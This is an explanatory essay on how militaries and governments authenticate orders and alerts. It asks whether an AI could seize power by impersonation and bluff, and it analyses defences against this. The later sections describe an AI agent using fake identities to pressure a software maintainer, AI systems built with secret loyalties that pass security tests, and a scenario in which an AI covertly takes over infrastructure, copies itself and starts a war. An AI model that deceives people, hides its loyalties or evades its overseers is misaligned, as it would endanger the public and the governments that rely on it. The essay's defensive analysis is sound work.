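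Targets can also ask for something that only the real person would know. In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received a call in what sounded like the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Bloomberg, the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A shared secret like this works even against a perfect voice clone, but anyone listening when it is said aloud learns it too.

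Challenge and response reduces this problem by changing the question each time. In the traditional military version, two radio stations hold the same secret table. One operator reads out a random challenge, and the other looks up the reply. An eavesdropper who records the exchange learns only one entry, and the stations replace the table regularly. If the reply is a single letter, a guess succeeds one time in 26, and guessing two replies in a row succeeds one time in 676. A correct reply shows that the other station has the table, but doesn't identify the person using it.

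A two-person rule requires two authorised people to agree before anyone acts on an order. If each would wrongly accept a forged order 10 percent of the time, and they judge it independently, both will accept it only 1 percent of the time. The benefit mostly disappears if they watch the same convincing video together and talk each other into believing it.

A digital signature lets a recipient check a message without sharing a secret with the sender. The sender keeps a private key and gives everybody a linked public key. The sender's computer reduces the message to a short number called a digest, which changes if anyone alters even a comma. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature.

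Small numbers can show how RSA, one of the older methods, works. Suppose the digest is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The sender raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If somebody had altered the message so that its digest became 5, the two numbers would not match. Anyone can work out the private key in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no known ordinary computer can factor in a useful time.

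### One order from headquarters to a brigade

These checks serve different purposes, and an order may pass through several of them. Suppose the chief of staff orders a brigade to return to barracks during a crisis. The sequence below is simplified and does not describe any particular army's system.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chief of staff gives the order to a duty officer in person | The duty officer knows who gave it | Whether the chief is acting freely and lawfully |
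| A second officer approves the written text | Two people agree on what the order is | Whether both are loyal |
| Headquarters numbers, dates and signs the order | Nothing yet to the brigade | |
| The brigade checks the signature, date and number | Someone with the headquarters key signed this exact text, and it is not an old order sent again | Who was using the key |
| The brigade commander calls headquarters on a listed number | Someone there confirms the order | Whether plotters hold the building |
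| A second brigade officer agrees before the troops move | The commander is not acting alone | Whether the original order was legitimate |

A forger outside the army who has only a cloned voice should fail the check in the fourth row, but a plotter inside headquarters might pass every check. The Berlin plotters of 1944 were nearly in this position.

Checking an order also takes time, and a commander under attack can't wait for two signatures and a call-back before she defends her base. Armies therefore let units protect themselves without new orders, so a false report of an attack might work better than a false order for getting a brigade to move. The Imedi bulletin reportedly had this effect on some Georgian units.

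### Nuclear orders

The American system for nuclear orders is among the strictest whose outline is public. The Congressional Research Service describes it in a *Defense Primer* on nuclear command and control. A president who decides to launch identifies himself to Pentagon officials with codes from a card he carries, nicknamed the biscuit. He then gives his order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces. The secretary of defence or an officer in the Pentagon's command centre may confirm that the order came from him.

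Further down the chain, launch crews compare the codes in an order with codes they keep under lock. A two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with a weapon or launching one alone. Many weapons also have permissive action links, locks that prevent them from being armed without the right code. Launch crews do not act on a voice, so a cloned presidential voice would be of little use against them.

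The system verifies who gave an order, but not whether the order is sane. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. According to the primer, a president doesn't need the agreement of his advisers or Congress. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they can't tell from a valid code whether an order is legal.

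Refusing every order without a valid code creates another problem, because an attack might kill whoever is supposed to send the code. Britain therefore puts a sealed letter from the prime minister aboard each of its nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions to follow if the government no longer exists. The letter needs no network, but the captain must first decide that the government has gone. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the captain's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If Hennessy is right, a system that would reject an unauthenticated order may still depend partly on a radio broadcast.

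### Hawaii's 38 minutes

Governments also authenticate public alerts, mainly when an agency sends them. In the United States, a federal gateway checks that an alert comes from an authorised agency before passing it to phone companies and broadcasters, but it does not check whether the emergency is real.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning ended with the words "This is not a drill." The state's emergency agency had sent it through the proper system, so even the most careful check of its origin would have confirmed that it was official.

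The Federal Communications Commission published a report on the mistake that April. A supervisor had begun an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the telephone. The recording opened and closed with the word "exercise", but it also included a statement that it was not a drill. The officer who sent the alert said he had believed the attack was real. His colleagues had understood that it was an exercise. The software required him to confirm his choice but did not require confirmation from a second person, who would probably have stopped him.

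The agency learned the truth almost at once but took much longer to tell the public.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The false alert goes out |
| 8:10 | The agency confirms with the US military's Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further copies but sends nothing to people who already have it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
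| 8:24 | Governor David Ige passes the correction on through Twitter |
| 8:45 | Phones receive a correction through the alert system |

The full correction took 38 minutes, although finding out that the alert was false took only three. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, and staff spent part of the delay deciding which type of alert they could use and consulting the federal emergency agency. Ige, who had known since about 8:09 that the alert was false, later admitted that he had forgotten his Twitter password. The agency then began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance.

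Until 8:45 the denial reached people piecemeal. Everyone knew that everyone else had received the warning, but someone who saw the denial on Twitter could not assume that her neighbours had seen it too. A deceiver would want this asymmetry, and a government can reduce it with little effort by preparing its counter-broadcast in advance.

Requiring authentication can also delay a correction. On 20 February 1971 an operator at the American national warning centre was supposed to send radio and television stations a routine test, but he mistakenly sent a real emergency message with the correct code word for that day. The first attempts to cancel it lacked the right code word, so an authenticated cancellation took about 40 minutes. By then many stations had ignored the message, failed to notice it or looked for confirmation from the news agencies. Ignoring or missing the message would have been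 alarming in a nuclear war, but that morning it did less harm than obeying it would have done.

### Labels and watermarks

Most recordings of leaders reach people through news sites and social media, which do not use code words. Technology and media companies have tried two kinds of marking to help people check these recordings.

One way to check a file is by its provenance label, a signed record of where the file came from and how it was edited. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches the record and signs it along with a digest of the picture. If someone later changes the picture without updating the record, the two no longer match. Leica, Sony and Nikon have built the standard into some cameras, Google's Pixel 10 phones attach the records to photographs,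 and OpenAI attaches them to videos made with Sora.

The other kind of marking is a watermark, a pattern that a generator hides in the picture or sound itself. Google's watermark exposed the false photograph of Nicolás Maduro leaving a plane. A watermark can survive some copying and compression that would strip an attached record. But it can identify only the output of generators that add it, and people can run freely available models that do not. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, which should increase coverage among companies that obey the law, but a hostile intelligence service is unlikely to comply.

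Viewers often do not see a video's label even when it has one. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a labelled Sora video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

A label can also be wrong. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user found that one of its cameras could sign a picture that had not started as a genuine signed photograph. Even a correct label would show only that a camera had recorded a scene, which could have been staged. It would not reveal that a captive president was reading a statement at gunpoint.

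For a president who expects trouble, labels are probably more useful for proving that his own videos are real than for catching fakes. A forger can leave the label off, and most genuine recordings lack one too, so a missing label proves nothing. But if a government had signed every official video for years, and officers knew where to check, an unsigned announcement of its surrender would look suspicious. The government would have to sign even routine announcements, and any genuine video it released unsigned in the rush of a coup would look suspicious too.

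Telling viewers that something is fake may not remove its effect. The experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* asked people whether a man was guilty of a crime and whether the video they had seen was a deepfake. As the title indicates, the videos still influenced viewers who had been warned. A commander who sees a warning also has to guess how many of her colleagues saw the video without one.

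### Truthful, free and loyal

Authentication links a message to a key, code or account, but it does not show that the person using it is telling the truth, speaking freely or on the government's side.

Some systems give a sender a secret way to signal that he has been captured. During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive taught its radio operators in occupied Europe to include deliberate mistakes in their messages, and to leave the mistakes out if they were caught. In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, an operator in the Netherlands, and made him continue transmitting. He left out the mistakes as he had been taught, but the people receiving his messages in London explained the warning away. Over the following year or so, London sent about fifty agents into German hands.

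Anyone who gains control of a signing key can produce signatures that pass the same checks as its owner's. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Their browsers checked the certificate as they were supposed to and generally accepted it, because the signature was valid. An insider who already has a key doesn't need to break in. Organisations can limit the damage by splitting a key between several people or by revoking it once they discover a theft, but a coup may be over before they discover it.

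Signatures also don't help when the network is down, because recipients can't verify a denial from the president that never reaches them. Radio, couriers and instructions agreed in advance are older and slower, but they can still help. A standing instruction such as "if you lose contact, stay in barracks and obey nobody new" gives officers something to follow when no message arrives, but it works only if the government needs them to stay in barracks.

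### Orders and news

An order works only if the recipient acts on it, so an army can require units to refuse by default. If the code is missing or wrong, the unit doesn't move, and it doesn't have to decide whether the cause was forgery or a clerical error. But a commander who hears that eight brigades have changed sides starts revising her estimate of who will win before she has checked the report, and no regulation can prevent that. Better protection for orders may therefore lead a deceiver to rely on false news instead.

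Strict rules about orders can still weaken false news indirectly. In the model of eleven commanders, each joins if she expects seven of her ten colleagues to do so. If the whole army knows that units practise refusing unauthenticated orders, she may think each colleague has only a 10 percent chance of moving without a valid order. She then expects about one to move, which puts the takeover's chance of holding at 0.14, far below the 2/3 she needs to join. A broadcast claiming that seven brigades have already moved would have to overcome this expectation as well as her doubts about the video.

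This works only if the rule is common knowledge. If each commander follows the rule but suspects that the others would not, a false report can still frighten her into joining the takeover. Regular joint exercises would help, because officers could see one another refuse. But rulers who fear coups often keep their forces apart, which prevents such exercises.

Refusing orders by default also protects whoever benefits from inaction. This was Hitler in July 1944 and, for a few hours in 1967, Lieutenant Arthur in Accra. If the Ghanaian army had refused to move without a signed order from headquarters, it would have had to wait for one from a building Arthur had already captured.

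## What an AI could add, and what it would still lack

People ran all the deceptions described so far, including those in which a computer generated the face or the voice. A future plotter could hand much more of the work to an AI, and some researchers worry that an AI might one day attempt a takeover for its own ends. Either way, the idea that it could win by bluff depends on five premises:

1. The AI can impersonate the right people convincingly and at scale.
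2. It can reach enough armed actors together that each expects the others to comply.
3. It can silence or discredit the real leaders for long enough.
4. Armed actors act before they check, in ways that are hard to undo.
5. The new alignment survives once people learn how it came about.

The bluff fails if any one of these premises is false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The bluff then works about 33 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, it works about 3 percent of the time. The premises also make one another more likely, since a deceiver who has silenced the president leaves commanders with less to check its claims against.

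### Impersonating the right people

In May 2026 police in Singapore disclosed that fraudsters had faked an entire meeting of national leaders. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim got a WhatsApp message, supposedly from the Secretary to the Cabinet, and joined a Zoom conference about the Strait of Hormuz. The president, the prime minister, other Singaporean officials and Canada's foreign minister appeared to take part, and the fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks. A supposed lawyer then asked for money. One victim lost at least S$4.9 million, or US$3.8 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*.

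The conference showed the victim a group of other people who seemed to accept what was going on, which a forged telephone call can't do. Ghana's generals used real meetings for much the same purpose in 1978. But the police concluded that the Singapore fraudsters had laid false audio over recorded video, because the lips didn't match the words and all the speech came through one account. The meeting was therefore probably not a live impersonation, and figures in a recording can't answer an unexpected question. A businessman might sit silently through a briefing by his president, but a brigade commander who hears that the government has changed will want to know what her orders are.

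Live calls using cloned voices have reportedly deceived officials in Mexico. Arab News' *Mexico busts network that used AI to clone VIP voices* reports the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his family and a bodyguard. Investigators allege that the family had extorted money from judges, governors and employees of the presidency since 2021. Someone posing as a senior figure's assistant would call first. A second caller, using a clone of the senior figure's voice, would then cite "orders from on high" and ask for money, a job for a relative or a contract for an associate.

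The FBI warned in May 2025 that people were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, often to other current or former officials, partly to gain access to personal accounts. CyberScoop reported that the FBI later found signs of the campaign going back to 2023, with impersonations of White House and cabinet-level officials. A hijacked account could help a forger more than a cloned voice could, because the owner's colleagues already trust messages from it.

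These cases show that a faked voice can fool high-ranking people, but they don't show how often the trick works, because failed attempts rarely make the news. The swindlers also had an easier task than a plotter would, because a swindler can call a hundred people and make money by fooling one. A plotter who called eleven commanders and fooled only one would have warned the other ten.

An AI agent has also tried this kind of deception. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) found that an agent under test had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused to do what it wanted. Getting seven brigades to move would be much harder than persuading one stranger, because the deceiver would have to overcome possible refusals by many officers who know one another and have procedures for checking orders.

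### Out-persuading experts

Once a commander accepts the voice, the caller still has to persuade her. AI has become very good at this, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change paid volunteers' opinions on British policy questions, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a non-political chat. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

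The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, they gave about 7 pence more to charity when professional canvassers persuaded them and about 21 pence more when an AI did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. A telephone call would probably impose much the same limit, because saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes and a human caller can talk just as fast.

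Participants were almost unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate, which would help a deceiver. But they were hearing about policy from a stranger. A commander who hears 37 claims about the state of her own army can compare each one with what she already knows, and may notice one that is false.

She also risks much more than a few pence by changing her mind. Suppose, generously, that a conversation with an AI could raise her estimate of a takeover's chance of success by 13 points, as it raised the participants' agreement. If she needs a 2/3 chance of success to join, that increase would be enough only if she had already put the chance above about 54 percent.

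The effect also fades, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months in the conversations that the researchers followed up. A plotter may need it to last only one night, but a new government would need another way to keep its officers' support. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive AI may not reach its targets, because authentication and verification systems control access to the places where it could talk to them.

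### Giving every commander the same story

An AI would clearly beat a human caller at talking to everyone at once. A human forger who spends five minutes on each of eleven commanders needs 55 minutes. If the first commander hangs up and immediately calls a colleague, nine of the other ten have heard nothing yet. An AI that talks to all eleven at once leaves no such gap. If the first commander asks a colleague whether the president is dead, he will say that he has just heard the same thing.

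This doesn't work nearly as well for a claim that the rest of the army has changed sides, because any colleague she reaches can tell her that his own brigade has not. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that seven of her ten colleagues have joined, and thinks that otherwise none has. If one colleague, picked at random, truthfully says he has not joined, her confidence that seven have joined should fall to about 55 percent. A second such answer should lower it to 21 percent, and a third to 3 percent. The forger could give each commander a different story, but two commanders who compared notes would soon find the contradictions.

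Separate calls still lack the shared audience of a broadcast, and posting AI-generated videos on social media doesn't solve this. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) mentions an Israeli-backed campaign that used such videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Such a video may reach many people, but like the fake General Zaluzhny's appeal, it encourages them to start something and doesn't show an officer that her colleagues are about to join in.

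*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, describes a more promising channel for a deceiver. In one scenario, an army relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies offer such systems, but most personnel use the most capable one. A group of senior officers with advanced hacking tools breaks into that system and has it advise everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is a fait accompli. The plotters then take the main government buildings, and nobody in the military seriously resists.

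Such an adviser could do much of what a radio station does in Singh's account. If officers know that nearly all their colleagues consult it in a crisis, each can assume that the others have received the same advice. It could also answer their questions and leave the president's denial out of its summary of the news. An officer who relies on a single assistant for everything she reads may not realise that anything is missing, whereas one with a second radio can find another station.

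An AI assistant can wrongly label a real video of a leader as fake, even if nobody has tampered with the assistant. Grok did this when it called Benjamin Netanyahu's café video AI-generated, according to NDTV. An officer who relied on an assistant to judge videos could make a bad mistake without ever seeing a forgery.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and the model of eleven commanders shows how this could help. Suppose four commanders use one adviser, four use a second and three use a third. A deceiver who controls one adviser misleads at most four of them. A commander who sees four colleagues moving estimates the takeover's chance of holding at only 0.41, so she does not move. A deceiver who controlled any two advisers would mislead at least seven commanders, enough to bring in the rest. The providers would therefore have to be independent,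 because three advisers built on the same underlying model might all have the weakness that let the deceiver into the first.

### Keeping the real leader quiet

A president today has more ways to reach the army than Árbenz had in 1954. If there were ten, and a deceiver had an independent 90 percent chance of blocking each one, all ten would stay blocked only about 35 percent of the time. Erdoğan needed just one open channel. The deceiver's odds improve if several channels run through the same network, because a single break-in could then close all of those. But a total shutdown would also close the deceiver's own channels, and officers would notice it.

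How much AI would help with the break-ins depends on who has it. Forethought says that armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattacks, but its scenarios assume the attacker has far better tools than everyone else. If defenders get similar tools first, they can find and fix many of the weaknesses an attacker would use. Forethought recommends using powerful AI to secure critical systems before developers release it widely.

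Discrediting the leader doesn't require breaking into anything, and experts can be slow to settle the resulting doubts, as the rumours about Netanyahu show. According to PolitiFact (2026), GetReal Security found no sign that AI had generated or altered the café video, but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. On 17 March, five days after the press conference that had started the rumour, Netanyahu posted a video of himself with the American ambassador. Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, said that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive showed that "the risk cuts both ways".

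Five days is far too long for an officer in the middle of a coup, and mixed laboratory results would not help her much. The ambassador's presence may have been more convincing than the forensic work, since the American government could have contradicted the video if he hadn't been there. A commander could telephone someone with the president, so this premise is most plausible if the deceiver has cut off communication with everyone around the president.

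### Acting before checking

The victim in Singapore paid before checking, and money sent to a swindler is hard to recover. Troops are often easier to recall. Major Remer's battalion sealed off Berlin's ministries for the plotters, and within the hour he was taking orders from Hitler. But killing a rival can't be undone, and an officer who has publicly declared for the new rulers will find it hard to take that back, because she may expect to hang for it.

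Her government can make it easier for her to change back. Suppose she has joined a false takeover and then learns that it has only a 20 percent chance of holding. On the earlier payoffs, staying with it is worth (0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 8), or −6.2. If the government has promised to execute everyone who joined, returning to its side is worth −8, so she does better to fight on. If it offers a pardon and she loses only a promotion, returning is worth perhaps −1, so she returns. A government whose officers fell for a forgery could therefore undo much of the damage by treating them as victims, provided they hear the offer and believe it is genuine.

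A false threat may work better than a false victory for getting an army to do something irreversible. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI called U3 uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers. Nobody in those armies has to be disloyal, because a government that expects an imminent attack will use its forces as intended.

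Governments close to war have some protection, because they can compare several sources of intelligence and speak to the other side, as EU monitors did by hotline during the Imedi broadcast. Fabricated intelligence is also only part of U3's takeover in Clymer's story. Before starting the war, U3 covertly takes control of its creators' infrastructure and copies itself around the world, and once the war has started it releases engineered diseases. The deception weakens its opponents, but U3 does not depend on armies believing that it has won.

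### Whom would the officers be joining?

An AI that wanted to rule openly would have trouble getting anyone to join it. In the model of the joining threshold, the new rulers can reward a commander who joins them and punish one who stands by. An AI without troops or money could do neither. If a and c are both zero, the threshold is 8/8, or 1, so even a very convincing report of victory would not persuade the commander to join. She would also have little reason to expect her colleagues to join, since no constitution, tradition or army recognises a machine's right to govern.

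Exposure might also unite people who agree on little else. Officers who despise their president may still prefer him to an unknown program, and each can probably guess that the others feel the same way. Opposition to the AI would then be a focal point, and a single public broadcast revealing the bluff could be enough to establish it. This is partly a guess, because nobody has yet had to respond to such an attempt, but it is a serious difficulty for the claim that an AI could rule by bluff alone.

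A bluff can still work after it is exposed. Officers who learn at noon that hardly anyone had joined the takeover at dawn still face an army that now obeys the new leader, and being seen opposing him is dangerous, as Davidson points out in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

Davidson also thinks that the plotters' claims have to be believable and backed by visible signs, such as troops in important buildings. An AI that controls only screens and telephones can't supply troops. Even an obedient army may not be enough. He mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because dissatisfaction was so widespread. In his view, sufficiently powerful AI could weaken that check by replacing people who refused to cooperate. But an AI that could run a country without them would no longer need to fake a takeover.

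The most obvious way around these problems is for the AI to support a general or politician who already has followers. Officers would then be deciding whether to follow him. Clymer's AI recruits human collaborators, though it also uses weapons and hidden factories. Forethought considers a related possibility, in which plotters use an AI that only pretends to share their aims. Their coup might succeed until the AI took power from them.

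The front would have to be someone whom officers expect one another to follow, which rules out most people. A lieutenant would have the same problem Arthur had in Accra. A popular general would have the standing, but he might need the AI less as more brigades joined him, and he could turn on it once he was in office. If the AI kept its role secret, revealing that role could still hurt him, but it would not necessarily bring him down, because by then his officers might fear punishment for joining more than they feared the AI. A human front therefore strengthens the argument for an AI takeover, but the front and his troops would do much of the work of holding power.

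### Machines that obey

The rest of the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends much less on bluff. It describes three ways advanced AI could let a few people seize a state. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with an AI workforce loyal only to him. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems pass security tests and later serve a hidden master. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

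Secret loyalties could spread from one generation of AI to the next. In one scenario, the head of a government AI project tells the systems that work for him to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt these successors without knowing about this loyalty. He later orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals find that they cannot override him.

A coup carried out by military robots does not require anyone to believe that it has already succeeded. If a robot obeys a false or unlawful order, its obedience doesn't depend on who seems likely to win or what the other robots will do. Whoever can give it orders has captured command of it and does not need to create a shared belief among officers. A president who proved on television that he was alive would not stop it. The useful protections are deciding who can give such machines orders, verifying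 that orders come from those people, and having a way to switch the machines off. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Captured machines could also make a bluff more believable, as American support did in Guatemala. The deceiver would have fewer people to fool, but only because some of the claimed force would be real.

The three authors stressed in April 2025 that all this required AI far beyond what existed then. By June 2026, AI could persuade people better than human experts in typed conversation, which was one of the abilities they had in mind. But loyal workforces and automated armies depend on what governments choose to deploy as well as on what AI can do. According to the report, AI could already learn to deceive its users about its intentions, but this deception was still basic and easy to discover.

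The whole army would not have to be automated or disloyal, either. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a mixed collection of AI systems would be harder to use in a coup, Davidson replied that 10 percent might be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90 percent would "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis. The loyal 10 percent would then present everyone with a fait accompli.

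The remark is plausible if the inactive machines stay inactive and no other force is strong enough to intervene. Arthur held the main sites in Accra for about four hours while most of the army waited, but the people around him could change their minds, and some did. Machines programmed to do nothing until the legal position was clear might wait much longer. But a loyal tenth of the machines could still lose to human soldiers who didn't wait, and a partly automated army might have many such soldiers.

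In Davidson's example, honest machines that refuse all doubtful orders leave the disloyal ones unopposed in the streets. An army could give some of the honest machines standing orders to defend particular places, such as parliament. A forger might then try to trick those machines into identifying the lawful troops arriving to help as the attackers.
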